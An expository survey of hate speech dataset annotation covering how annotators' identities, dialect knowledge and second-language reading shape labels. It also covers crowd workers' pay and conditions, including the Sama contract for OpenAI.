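A trait can be nearly useless for predicting one person's label and still determine the label a dataset records. Suppose an annotator pool has two groups of equal size, and 55% of group A and 45% of group B call a certain post hateful.

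Overall, half the labels are "hateful". If "hateful" counts as 1 and "not hateful" as 0, the variance of the labels is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 away from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Group membership therefore explains 0.0025/0.25, or 1%, of the variance. Someone who knew an annotator's group would guess that person's label correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

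The majority vote can still depend heavily on the group. Voting averages out individual differences, so the small shared tendency becomes decisive as the panel grows:

| Annotators on the panel | Chance that a panel from A votes "hateful" | Chance that a panel from B does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Very large panels from groups A and B would almost certainly give the post opposite labels. Researchers who compare group averages and researchers who predict individual labels can therefore both be right about how much identity matters.

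Hate speech datasets rarely have more than a handful of annotators per post. With three annotators, the label depends much less on which demographic group they come from than on which members of that group happen to read the post. The effect of group identity becomes visible over thousands of posts, and software trained on those posts can learn it.

The label also reverses only if the post is borderline. If 85% of group A and 75% of group B call a post hateful, the gap is still ten points, but large panels from both groups give the same label. Sap and colleagues' anti-Black posts seem to have been like this, since both Black and white workers rated them well above the middle of the scale. An annotator pool's composition should therefore matter least for explicit abuse and most for ambiguous posts that split annotators almost evenly.

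### Confounding, crude categories and American samples

None of these studies shows that an identity causes a label. Annotators' traits are associated with one another, so a difference between racial groups may partly reflect differences in age, religion or politics. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating the effect of each trait with the others held constant. Sap and colleagues, in their first study, calculated correlations for each trait separately.

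Holding beliefs constant can also mislead. Suppose that experiencing racism leads Black people to take it more seriously, and so to label more posts as racist. An analysis that compares only people with the same beliefs would then find little effect of race, because it excludes the differences in belief through which race affects labels. Race may therefore matter even though beliefs predict labels better than race does.

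Crude categories can also hide differences. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki divided annotators into white people and people of colour, which they acknowledge is a coarse measure of social position, and Kumar and colleagues divided them into minority and non-minority. In Pei and Jurgens' results, Black annotators rated comments 0.29 points higher than white annotators did, and Hispanic annotators rated them 0.30 points lower. A single "non-white" category with equal numbers of Black and Hispanic annotators and no one else would show almost no difference from white annotators.

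Finer categories make the groups smaller, which creates the same problem as with the 67 transgender annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin had only 64 hate speech test labels from non-binary annotators and warn readers not to trust the results for such groups. They suggest asking every annotator to label a shared set of disputed posts. This would improve comparisons considerably, although researchers would still need to recruit enough people from the smaller groups.

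Nearly all this evidence comes from the United States, whose racial categories and liberal-conservative divide do not transfer easily to other countries. Sap and colleagues suggest studying caste in India, for example, which an American questionnaire would not cover. Nationality and dialect can also affect labels, as the next section explains.

Instructions may matter as much as geography. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal opinions and did not define toxic language, and they acknowledge that detailed definitions might reduce the differences they found. The studies therefore apply most directly to descriptive annotation and may overstate how much identity affects labels in a prescriptive dataset with good guidelines.

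### Which details are worth collecting

These results strengthen the case for releasing each annotator's labels under an anonymous code, since a person's past labels predict their future ones better than demographics do. These labels also cost nothing extra to collect.

The case for recording annotators' personal details is strongest for attitudes related to the dataset's subject. A team that labels racism could ask about beliefs on racial inequality, and a team that labels misogyny could ask about sexist attitudes. Political leaning and views on free speech are also worth recording. The questions need not take long. Sap and colleagues replaced each questionnaire with a single question in their second study, and they recommend that dataset creators publish annotators' attitude scores. The answers are sensitive, and few people will readily admit to prejudice, so summaries for the whole pool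 are safer than scores linked to each person.

Researchers also have reason to ask annotators whether they have been targeted, since Kumar and colleagues found that this experience had a larger effect than race or gender. Asking these questions after labelling lets the posts influence the answers, but asking just before may influence the labels. A team that works with the same annotators for several weeks could ask on a separate day.

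How useful it is to record annotators' demographics depends on what the dataset covers. Sexual orientation and the importance of religion to the annotator had some of the larger effects on labels, but few dataset papers report either. Whether an annotator belongs to the group under attack is worth recording because disagreements tend to concern posts that mention identities, although members of the group are not always stricter. Race is more informative when recorded in several categories than in two.

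Gender, age and education, which papers report more often, have weak or inconsistent effects on the labels. Reporting them still helps readers see who the annotators were, but a paper that reports only these three leaves out most of what the evidence suggests could affect the labels.

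## Language and dialect proficiency

Annotators can mislabel a post because they do not fully understand it. Even a fluent speaker may miss a regional insult or mistake a friendly phrase for an attack.

### What annotators need beyond grammar

Annotators need to know how people use words as well as what the words mean. An annotator who doesn't know the slang word "pikey", a British insult for Gypsies and Travellers, cannot tell that a post containing it attacks an ethnic group. Slurs that a community has reclaimed are harder, because the same word can express contempt or solidarity. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, contrast two published test sentences, "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights".

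Other posts require local knowledge. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung et al., 2023) includes a joke about why someone planted trees in Harlem. Its racism is clear only to readers who know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York and recognise the comparison of Black people to monkeys. Another post mentions the repeal of "377A", which means little to anyone who has not heard of Singapore's former law against sex between men. Irony requires similar knowledge, since readers have to judge whether the writer could seriously hold the view expressed.

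A polite phrase in one Arabic dialect can be an insult in another. *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (Bergman and Diab, 2022) gives the example of a Levantine phrase that means "may you have good health" but "go to hell" in Moroccan Arabic, probably because the word for health also means fire in Morocco (*OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection*, 2020). A Moroccan annotator could therefore label a Syrian's good wishes as abuse.

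### What "native Arabic speaker" leaves out

Bensalem and colleagues reviewed 54 Arabic works and found that almost 60% did not report whether the annotators knew the dialects in the dataset. Four gave minimal information. One, for example, stated only that the annotator had a solid understanding of Arabic dialects in general. Many papers described the annotators as native Arabic speakers without specifying their dialect. Papers that did name the annotators' dialect mostly described datasets in a single dialect, but 37 of the 54 datasets mix several.

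Describing an annotator as a "native speaker" of Arabic is uninformative because the dialects differ so much that the annotator might understand every word of a post or only a few. Bergman and Diab consider Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian. Educated speakers share Modern Standard Arabic, but they learn it at school and seldom use it in conversation or on social media.

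Bergman and Diab, who worked at Meta, studied Facebook posts from ten Arab countries, about 3,000 from each. They compared the labels of annotators living in Morocco with those of experts from each post's country. The Morocco-based annotators agreed with the experts most often on Moroccan posts, at 87%. The annotators were also more lenient towards Moroccan posts than towards those from any other country except Saudi Arabia. They may have missed harmless idioms and jokes in other dialects, or been less willing to give foreigners the benefit of the doubt.

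The 87% could partly reflect easier material. The experts agreed with one another on 92% of Moroccan posts but only 64% of Egyptian ones, so nobody could have matched the Egyptian experts as consistently as the Moroccan ones.

*Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) tests whether annotators of existing datasets agreed less about more dialectal sentences. The researchers used software to score each sentence from 0 (standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal), then compared the scores with how often all annotators agreed. In eight of 12 datasets on subjects such as hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment, annotators were clearly less likely to be unanimous about more dialectal sentences. The original teams had assigned sentences without regard to dialect, so annotators were presumably labelling some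 in dialects they did not speak. Keleg and colleagues could not confirm this because they had no details about the annotators.

Annotators can agree on a label without fully understanding the text. In a dataset of YouTube comments, annotators from Iraq, Egypt and Libya all labelled one strongly dialectal comment as hate speech. The comment contained "you insect" in standard Arabic, so they could have guessed the label without understanding the rest.

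### African American English

Dialect affects labels in English too. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. In Davidson and colleagues' dataset, this likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". The researchers then trained a classifier on the dataset. Among tweets that annotators had considered inoffensive, it labelled 46% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white Americans.

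Sap and colleagues also tested whether telling annotators about dialect would change their labels. Three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers judged 1,351 tweets, and five people from each group labeled each tweet. The first group received no information about the author. The second saw the tweet's estimated dialect and instructions to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The researchers encouraged the third group to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

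| Information given to workers | Offensive to them | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to judge that a tweet could offend anyone. Workers were significantly less likely to be offended themselves only when the instructions emphasised race.

Workers labelled fewer tweets as offensive, but their labels were not necessarily more accurate. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that workers may have been influenced by a wish not to seem prejudiced. They did not compare the labels with the judgements of African American English speakers, so the experiment cannot show whether workers understood the tweets any better.

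Later studies supported the finding of bias more firmly than the proposed remedy. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Davidson and two co-authors trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five predicted abuse more often in AAE. In their 2021 study of annotators' attitudes, Sap and colleagues found that workers with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so those beliefs explained less than 1% of the variation. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that information about an author's dialect or race can reinforce annotators' prejudices. Giving outsiders this information is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting people who speak the dialect.

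### Labelling in a second language

Many crowd workers label English text as second-language speakers, probably including most of the Venezuelans who worked on the 2018 Twitter dataset. Psychologists have found that bilingual people feel swearwords less strongly in their second language and sometimes make different moral judgements in it. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested whether working in a second language makes hate speech labels less stable.

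Researchers recruited 30 people on Prolific who spoke German as their first language and English as their second. Participants labelled 96 texts from a test set of 99 English texts with expert German translations. They read half in English and half in German, and used a short definition of hateful language. At least two weeks later they labelled the same texts again, half in the same language and half in the other. Twenty-eight people completed both rounds, and the researchers analysed responses from the 22 who passed every attention check.

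On average, participants gave a text the same label both times in only 74.5% of cases. They were no less consistent when the language changed (76.9%) than when it stayed the same (72.3%), and this small difference may be due to chance, given so few texts and people. Consistency varied far more between individuals, from 20% to 91.6%.

The result is mildly reassuring about bilingual annotators, because participants who understood the English texts poorly should have changed their labels more often when they read the German versions. But many of the texts concerned specific events, and participants who lacked the background knowledge could have misunderstood both versions in the same way. The study included no native English speakers, so it doesn't show whether they would have chosen different labels.

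### Five countries, one language

Lee and colleagues designed the CREHate dataset to measure how much labels differ between English-speaking countries. It contains 980 posts from Social Bias Frames and 600 they collected from Australian, British, Singaporean and South African sources. Five annotators from each of those four countries and the United States labelled every post, and a majority vote decided each country's label. In total, 1,061 people took part.

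All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom.

Much of this disagreement has little to do with nationality, because small panels often disagree anyway. When Lee and colleagues drew panels of five at random from all the annotators of a post, pairs of panels agreed on 81% of posts, only slightly more than pairs of countries did. If the remaining disagreements had divided the panels in similar proportions, five random panels would have been unanimous on about 61% of posts. Nationality therefore lowered the consensus rate by perhaps five percentage points. It had a larger effect between particular countries, such as Singapore and South Africa, which agreed seven points less often than pairs of random panels.

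Two of the researchers reviewed 400 disputed posts to identify likely reasons why annotators disagreed. They most often chose sarcasm, followed by personal bias on divisive subjects. Posts from the four newly sampled countries were more likely to lack information that an outsider would need. These reasons are the researchers' interpretations, because the annotators did not explain their choices.

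Local annotators may know more about a post without being fairer judges of it. One post called the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". The Australian and British panels labelled it hateful, but the Singaporean panel did not. The Singaporeans may have understood the context better, or they may have shared a prejudice against a local minority. We can't tell which from a single national label. Lee and colleagues recommend studying ethnic differences within countries such as Singapore.

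Recruitment may also have contributed to the differences, since the Singaporean annotators came from a platform called Tictag, the Americans from Mechanical Turk and the rest from Prolific. Even so, CREHate gives researchers good reason not to treat fluent English speakers as interchangeable.

### How to check proficiency

Researchers can check proficiency in several ways, all with gaps:

| Method | What it checks | What it can miss |
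|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Which languages and dialects people believe they know | Overconfidence, or knowledge gained only from television |
| Country filter | Nationality or present location | Migrants and regional dialects |
| Residence and life history | Long experience of a country | Differences between its communities |
| Language test | Vocabulary and comprehension | Slang, dialect and politics, unless the test includes them |
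| Trial labelling | Agreement with experts or other annotators | Shared misunderstandings, and subtle posts if the trial is easy |

Self-reported dialect familiarity was a poor guide to annotators' accuracy in Abu Farha and Magdy (2022), *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*. The researchers asked 22 native Arabic speakers to identify sarcasm in 1,400 sentences whose writers had already said whether they meant to be sarcastic. Annotators generally did best on Egyptian Arabic or their own dialect. But North African annotators who said they were unfamiliar with Levantine Arabic recognised sarcasm in it better than those who said they knew it. Only four North Africans took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

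Location is also an imperfect guide to dialect. When Bergman and Diab sampled posts from Saudi Arabia, country experts identified 74% of the Arabic posts as not Saudi, possibly because of migration. Recruiting annotators by location could produce a similar mixture. Lee and colleagues required annotators to be citizens and current residents who had spent most of their lives in the country.

Language tests may not measure the skill an annotation task requires. Bergman and Diab note that many ready-made Arabic tests cover Modern Standard Arabic, so a good score reveals little about whether someone understands Moroccan slang. Abu Farha and Magdy's entry test used only clearly sarcastic or clearly sincere sentences, so it would exclude careless workers but not those who miss subtle sarcasm.

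For *HATEDAY*, a dataset of 240,000 tweets, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) hired three annotators for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The annotators labelled trial rounds of 100 posts until their agreement, corrected for chance, reached 0.7. These trials help annotators apply the guidelines consistently, but three people are unlikely to know every major Arabic dialect, however well they agree.

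A stronger check would combine life history with a short test written by speakers of the dialect. Candidates could be given slang, irony and harmless phrases that look abusive, and explain each one in their own words. Annotators also need a way to decline posts they do not understand, as Bergman and Diab recommend. In CREHate, about 3–7% of the original answers were "I don't know".

Even a qualified team has to match posts to annotators who know the dialect, which is difficult because short texts often fit several. In Abu Farha and Magdy's study, Levantine speakers correctly identified only 29% of Levantine sentences. *NADI 2024* (2024), on Arabic dialect identification, describes asking native speakers from ten countries a more suitable question, whether each sentence was valid in a dialect of their own country, so a sentence could belong to more than one. Keleg and colleagues suggest reserving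 dialect specialists for strongly dialectal sentences, which software can also identify more accurately.

### Languages with few qualified annotators

Language proficiency checks are hardest to apply where few suitable annotators are available. *Bhaasha, Bhasa, Zaban* (2025), a survey of South Asian languages, reports that the need for proficient annotators limits how much data researchers can collect.

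Even fewer people can label posts that mix languages. Someone writing in Hindi and English may switch within a sentence and spell the Hindi words in Latin letters, so the annotator has to know both languages and the informal spelling. *TeamHerald@CHIPSAL 2026* (2026), a paper on Nepali memes, lists unclear language boundaries, inconsistent spelling and disagreement between annotators as common problems with such material.

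Researchers often give a few people several roles. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech dataset, used five annotators, hired partly for "linguistic proficiency", and assigned three to each language, so at least one person must have covered more than one language. For *BIDWESH* (2025), experts in three regional dialects of Bangla translated sentences into their dialect and then labelled them, 3,061 for each region. They knew the dialects well, but they also knew what they meant each sentence to convey, and other speakers might read it differently. The translated sentences may also not resemble what people in the region would write themselves.

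*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) separated these roles more clearly. Translators adapted test sentences into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese with help from language models, and three native speakers of each language, all trained in linguistics, then checked a large sample. They rejected about 5% as nonsensical because of translation errors or cultural mismatches. Their kappa was 0.85, but the researchers had designed the sentences to be unambiguous, so agreement on real posts would probably be lower.

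The shortage matters because detection systems also perform unevenly across languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages on hateful sentences and harmless ones that resembled them. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system told the two kinds of sentence apart less well than an individual native-speaking annotator. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

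When a team can't find enough qualified annotators, Bergman and Diab recommend covering fewer language varieties rather than accepting poorer labels. For example, a team with only Moroccan annotators could publish a Moroccan Arabic dataset instead of one described simply as "Arabic".

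## Pay and working conditions

Crowdsourcing platforms usually pay annotators by the task, universities pay students by the hour or a fixed sum, and outsourcing firms pay salaries. Some annotators receive course credit instead of money, and others receive nothing. Researchers who label their own data normally get no extra pay, but they benefit from the resulting publication.

Describing annotators as "paid" gives little information about what they received. In their review of annotation reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted any reward as payment, including gift cards and course credit offered as an incentive. They counted annotators as unpaid if they were authors, volunteers, or students labelling texts for a course assignment.

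### What a price per post is worth

Suppose a team pays $0.05 per post. An annotator who needs 20 seconds for each can label 180 posts in an hour and earn $9.00. She also spends unpaid time searching for tasks and labelling posts that the team later rejects. If this takes 15 minutes for every paid hour, she earns $9.00 in 75 minutes, or $7.20 an hour, slightly less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

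For a price of *p* dollars per post, *t* seconds per post and *u* unpaid minutes per paid hour,

hourly wage = (3,600*p* ÷ *t*) × 60 ÷ (60 + *u*).

The result depends heavily on speed, even at the same price:

| Seconds per post | Posts per paid hour | Paid time only | With 15 unpaid minutes per paid hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 | $18.00 | $14.40 |
| 20 | 180 | $9.00 | $7.20 |
| 40 | 90 | $4.50 | $3.60 |

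An annotator who looks up an unfamiliar slur, or rereads a post to decide whether it is ironic, earns less than one who guesses.

Researchers who convert a payment per task into an hourly wage often have to estimate how long the task takes. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), Mechanical Turk workers labelled parts of scientific abstracts for an average of about $0.30 per abstract. The researchers had aimed for $10 an hour, based on a typical reading speed. The same payment came to $11.36 an hour at the pace of their biomedical expert, and $13.98 at the median pace in an earlier study. None of these figures is based on how long the workers in this study took. Amazon also charged a 40% fee, so the project spent more than the workers received.

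For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki report a median measured task time of 49 minutes and median pay of $8.57 an hour. These figures are consistent with a flat payment of $7 per task. If annotators were paid this amount, those who took more than 58 minutes earned less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

### What crowd workers have earned

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams et al., 2018) is the largest study of wages on the platform, but its data date from 2014 to 2017. A browser plugin recorded when 2,676 workers accepted and submitted tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% averaged more than $7.25. The average employer paid over $11 an hour, but the employers who paid least posted far more of the work.

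The result also depends on which minutes count as work. When Hara and colleagues grouped tasks into periods of work, the median wage was $3.18 an hour excluding the gaps between tasks and $1.77 including gaps of up to a minute. Workers also lost time on tasks they started but never submitted, and on work that employers rejected. The sample may not be typical, because workers chose to install the plugin, which was designed to show them their hourly wage.

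*Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) measured unpaid time more closely, using a plugin that tracked 100 Mechanical Turk workers for a week, through 40,903 tasks. The median wage was $3.76 an hour for paid time and $2.83 once unpaid time was included. Workers spent the most unpaid time on tasks that timed out before they could submit them. The study did not count time spent reading instructions as unpaid work, so it probably understates unpaid time for hate speech annotators, who may have long guidelines to read.

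Toxtli and colleagues describe the unpaid share as 33% of workers' time, but judging by the two wages they report, it appears to have been a third of *paid* time, or a quarter of the total. If a third of all the workers' time had been unpaid, the wage would have fallen to about $2.50.

Older surveys by the International Labour Organization, covering 3,500 people in 75 countries, found nearly the same ratio of unpaid to paid time. Gizmodo reported that workers on five platforms averaged $4.43 an hour, or $3.31 when unpaid time is counted. Both sources imply about 20 unpaid minutes per paid hour. At that ratio, the annotator who earns $9.00 per paid hour would earn $6.75 per hour worked.

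Amazon Mechanical Turk has closed (*Closure FAQs*, 2026), so earnings on Prolific are now a better guide to academic crowd work. *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (Adamo and Cantarella, 2026) surveyed British participants between December 2024 and May 2025. The 1,377 who also supplied their platform records had earned an average of £22 in their most recent week of work, and reported working an average of about nine and a half hours. Dividing one average by the other gives only £2.33 an hour, but this figure is very rough because participants estimated their hours from memory, and the hours vary enormously and may include waiting for studies.

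Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. The previous minimum, £5 or $6.50, had not changed since 2014. Prolific participants are independent contractors, so the platform can set a rate below the legal minimum for employees. Its recommended £9 is below the British minimum for adults, which rose in April 2026 to £12.71 for people aged 21 and over and £10.85 for those aged 18 to 20, according to the Work Foundation's *National Living Wage rises by 4.1% for 2.4 million people*.

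The minimum also doesn't guarantee each participant £6 an hour. Every participant in a study receives the same fixed reward, which Prolific checks against the median completion time. If a study pays exactly the minimum, the slower half of participants earn less than £6 an hour. If median hourly pay falls below the minimum, Prolific asks the researcher to make up the difference. Workers surveyed for *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) wanted more than the minimum. On average, the lowest rate they considered acceptable for long-running studies was about $10.50 an hour on Prolific and about $13 on Mechanical Turk.

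Fairwork (2023), a research project that rates digital platforms, found that almost none had a policy ensuring that all workers earned their local minimum wage. Its *Cloudwork Report 2025* (2025) covers 16 platforms, including data annotation services, and four of them ensured a minimum wage, according to Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025). Platforms without such a policy may still pay some workers well.

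Workers on Mechanical Turk faced other problems besides low pay. Kauffman, who helped to organise them, describes employers rejecting completed work in bulk and faulty algorithms suspending accounts. Members of one household could be banned for sharing an internet connection. Workers had about a month's notice of the closure, and many heard about it from one another.

Researchers can reduce some of these risks themselves. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a dataset for comparing news articles, let annotators appeal rejections and paid $0.15 instead of $0.26 for rejected work that included valid comments.

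### Rates that hate speech projects have published

Few teams have published the rate they paid annotators. Annotators for the 2021 emoji dataset earned £16 an hour, nearly twice the British minimum wage of £8.91 at the time. More recent projects have paid very different amounts.

Tonneau and colleagues paid the 36 annotators of *HateDay* (2024) $5 to $24 an hour net, depending on country of residence, education and experience. *Directed Social Regard* (2026), which covers potentially toxic text, hired four temporary workers through a staffing agency for eight weeks, at about 20 hours a week. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recruited three annotators in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria to label YouTube comments, some of them misogynistic or transphobic.

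| Project | Published pay | Comparison with a minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Tonneau and colleagues, 12 languages or countries | $5–24 an hour, net | Not possible without the rate for each country |
| *Directed Social Regard* | $15 an hour | About twice the US federal minimum, but below that of some states |
| Koch and colleagues, India | INR 400 a day ($4.40) | Above the national floor of INR 178 set in 2019, but well below Delhi's 2025 rate for unskilled work, about INR 710 |
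| Koch and colleagues, Kenya | KES 1,360–1,808 a day ($10.47–13.92) | More than twice the rate for a general labourer in Nairobi set in late 2024, about KES 620 |
| Koch and colleagues, Nigeria | NGN 11,775 a day ($8.60) | More than four times the national minimum set in 2024, about NGN 2,700 |

The daily minimums for Delhi, Kenya and Nigeria are monthly rates divided by 26 working days.

The Indian rate is very low. Each annotator labelled 3,200 comments in about 10 to 12 hours, or one every 11 to 14 seconds. If a paid day was eight hours and the team paid for part days, an Indian annotator received about $6 in total, or about a fifth of a cent per comment.

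The GENDIS pay rates may be given in the wrong unit. HateDay, which shares four authors with GENDIS and also employed three Indian citizens, paid everyone at least $5 an hour. The GENDIS rates would be much closer to HateDay's if they were hourly, but Koch and colleagues describe them as daily in both local currency and dollars.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports the same pay range as HateDay, $5 to $24, for a team of the same size. The two projects may have used the same annotators, so the second range is weak evidence of what other teams pay.

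Other recent papers mention pay but give no rate. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, reports paying its annotators "in accordance with international wage standards". No single hourly wage standard applies worldwide, so readers cannot check this. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of online gender-based violence, gave money to civil society organisations in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria, partly to pay the annotators, but does not specify how much each annotator received.

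### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

The best-known dispute over annotators' pay concerns Sama, the firm in Kenya that labelled violent, hateful and sexually abusive text for OpenAI. According to a TIME investigation of January 2023, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. About three dozen workers, in three teams, did the labelling.

Sama disputed several of the workers' claims:

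| Point in dispute | Workers' accounts and TIME's findings | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2, depending on seniority and performance | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some workers only in groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

A worker with 250 passages would have had just over two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight minutes for a worker with 70. Some passages were longer than 1,000 words, which would take about four minutes to read at a normal pace, so a worker could finish 250 only if most passages were short.

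OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, about six to nine times what TIME found that workers took home. Sama replied that the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Those costs are real, but they don't show whether the workers' share was fair. Kenya has no single minimum wage. TIME compared the pay with the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, which was more than the lowest pay in either account. This comparison is slightly unfair to Sama because minimum wages are normally stated before tax.

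All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. One described recurring visions after reading an account of sexual abuse committed in front of a child. These four accounts do not show how common such harm was among the other workers. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after it had collected images for a separate OpenAI project, including some that were illegal in the United States. OpenAI attributed the collection of illegal images to a miscommunication. Most of the annotators moved to work without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all work involving sensitive content, including moderation for Facebook.

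In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. Two months later, four former Sama workers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their treatment and regulate such outsourcing. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Facebook moderators could sue Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya. The ruling weakened the defence that foreign companies cannot be sued there over workers whom a local contractor employs. It addressed only jurisdiction, and did not decide whether anyone had mistreated the OpenAI annotators.

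### Whether pay should depend on where annotators live

Many projects pay annotators less if they live in a poorer country, a practice called location-adjusted pay, which can lead to unequal pay for identical work. Three annotators, an American, a Nigerian and a German, each labelled the same 20,000 English tweets for HateDay. At 20 seconds per tweet, that is about 111 hours of work each, worth $556 at the project's lowest rate and $2,667 at its highest. Tonneau and colleagues did not publish what each annotator earned.

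Supporters of adjusting pay to local prices point out that a dollar buys more in Lagos than in New York, so equal dollar rates give annotators unequal standards of living. Lower rates also let a team with a fixed grant hire more people and cover more languages. A very high rate may pressure people into distressing work they would otherwise refuse, and some universities cap pay rates for this reason, according to Prolific.

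Opponents reply that a label is equally useful wherever the annotator lives, and that hateful text is just as unpleasant to read in a low-wage country. Kauffman argues that technology companies have built global systems for buying labour, often at extremely low rates. The concern about undue pressure is also an argument against low pay, since a person who badly needs money may accept distressing work at almost any rate.

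Much of the disagreement is about whether to adjust pay for local prices or to use the local minimum wage. Adjusting for prices aims to give annotators in different countries the same living standard. Suppose prices in one country are a third of those in a richer one. An annotator there who earns $5 an hour can buy as much as one who earns $15 in the richer country. If the team instead pays a local minimum wage of $1.50, the annotator can buy only as much as someone who earns $4.50 in the richer country, and the existing gap in wages remains.

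Local minimum wages are a poor benchmark for other reasons too. The CrossNews-UA team aligned its prices with Ukraine's minimum of $1.12 an hour. At $0.26 per pair of articles, an annotator would reach that minimum by completing one pair every 14 minutes. Annotators may also be highly qualified. The Kenyan and Nigerian annotators of GENDIS had backgrounds in fields such as law, engineering and medicine, so the minimum wage for unskilled work is a poor measure of what their time is worth.

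Workers may also earn too little to live on even when their hourly rate is above the minimum. DiPLab's *Microwork in Egypt* (2026) found that data workers earned an average of $58.76 a month on platforms, for 12.3 hours of work a week. This is about $1.10 an hour, compared with roughly $0.70 for someone working 48 hours a week at the national minimum wage of $147 a month. But the data workers' platform earnings were only 40% of that monthly minimum, and 83% said they did the work mainly out of financial necessity.

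Adjusting pay for local prices is defensible if the team sets a floor well above the local minimum wage and publishes the rate for each country. Paying the same rate everywhere is simpler and safer when only a few annotators live in cheaper countries, because the extra cost is small. Neither approach helps if the common rate is low. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) reports that a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, along with 15 interviews, also found poor working conditions there, although the union had an interest in drawing attention to them.

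### Whether better pay improves the labels

Prolific, which earns a fee on what researchers pay, tells them that fair pay leads to better data and cites a study of Mechanical Turk participants. However, an older experiment by Mason and Watts (2009), *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, found that Mechanical Turk workers who earned more completed more tasks, but no more accurately. Neither study was about hate speech, where careful reading may matter more than in simple puzzles.

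In GENDIS, the Indian annotators had the lowest pay but the highest agreement, at 0.77 after correcting for chance, compared with 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria. The comments, languages and annotators also differed between the countries, so pay may still have had an effect. But annotators on low pay can evidently agree with each other, so a team cannot use high agreement as evidence that it paid enough.

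The method of payment may matter more than the amount. Paying per post gives annotators an incentive to rush, which an hourly wage removes. *From Variance to Invariance*, a study of labelling narratives in news, compromised by offering each student a fixed €912.60 for an estimated 50 hours, or about €18.25 an hour. Students who worked faster still earned more per hour, but the estimate allowed four to ten minutes per document, enough time to read it carefully.

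Evidence that pay affects how much people work is stronger. Adamo and Cantarella found that Prolific workers adjusted their effort to the pay they expected, both in an experiment and in their ordinary work. In their ordinary work, they responded less to unexpected changes in pay, largely because many did not notice them. A well-advertised rate should therefore attract more work than an occasional bonus.

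Pay may also change who takes part. About 79% of the British participants in that study had a job, so for many of them Prolific supplemented other income. Unpaid annotation excludes many people who depend on annotation for most of their income. On a global platform, low dollar rates should appeal most to people in countries where a dollar buys the most. This may help explain why so many Venezuelans labelled the 2018 Twitter dataset, although its creators did not test this.

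### Pay as a measure of ethics

In *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), Shmueli and colleagues challenge the view, held by some researchers, that fair pay is the main ethical question about annotation. They accept that pay matters, but argue that researchers should also consider risks such as psychological harm and the exposure of workers' private information, which a good wage does not remove.

Koch and colleagues cite the same paper as a reason to publish their actual rates instead of just stating that they paid their annotators. Readers can then judge whether the pay was fair, and in this case notice how low the Indian rate was. But they cannot tell from the rates alone how much hateful text each annotator had to read in a day, whether annotators could skip a post without losing money, or whether anyone checked how they were coping.

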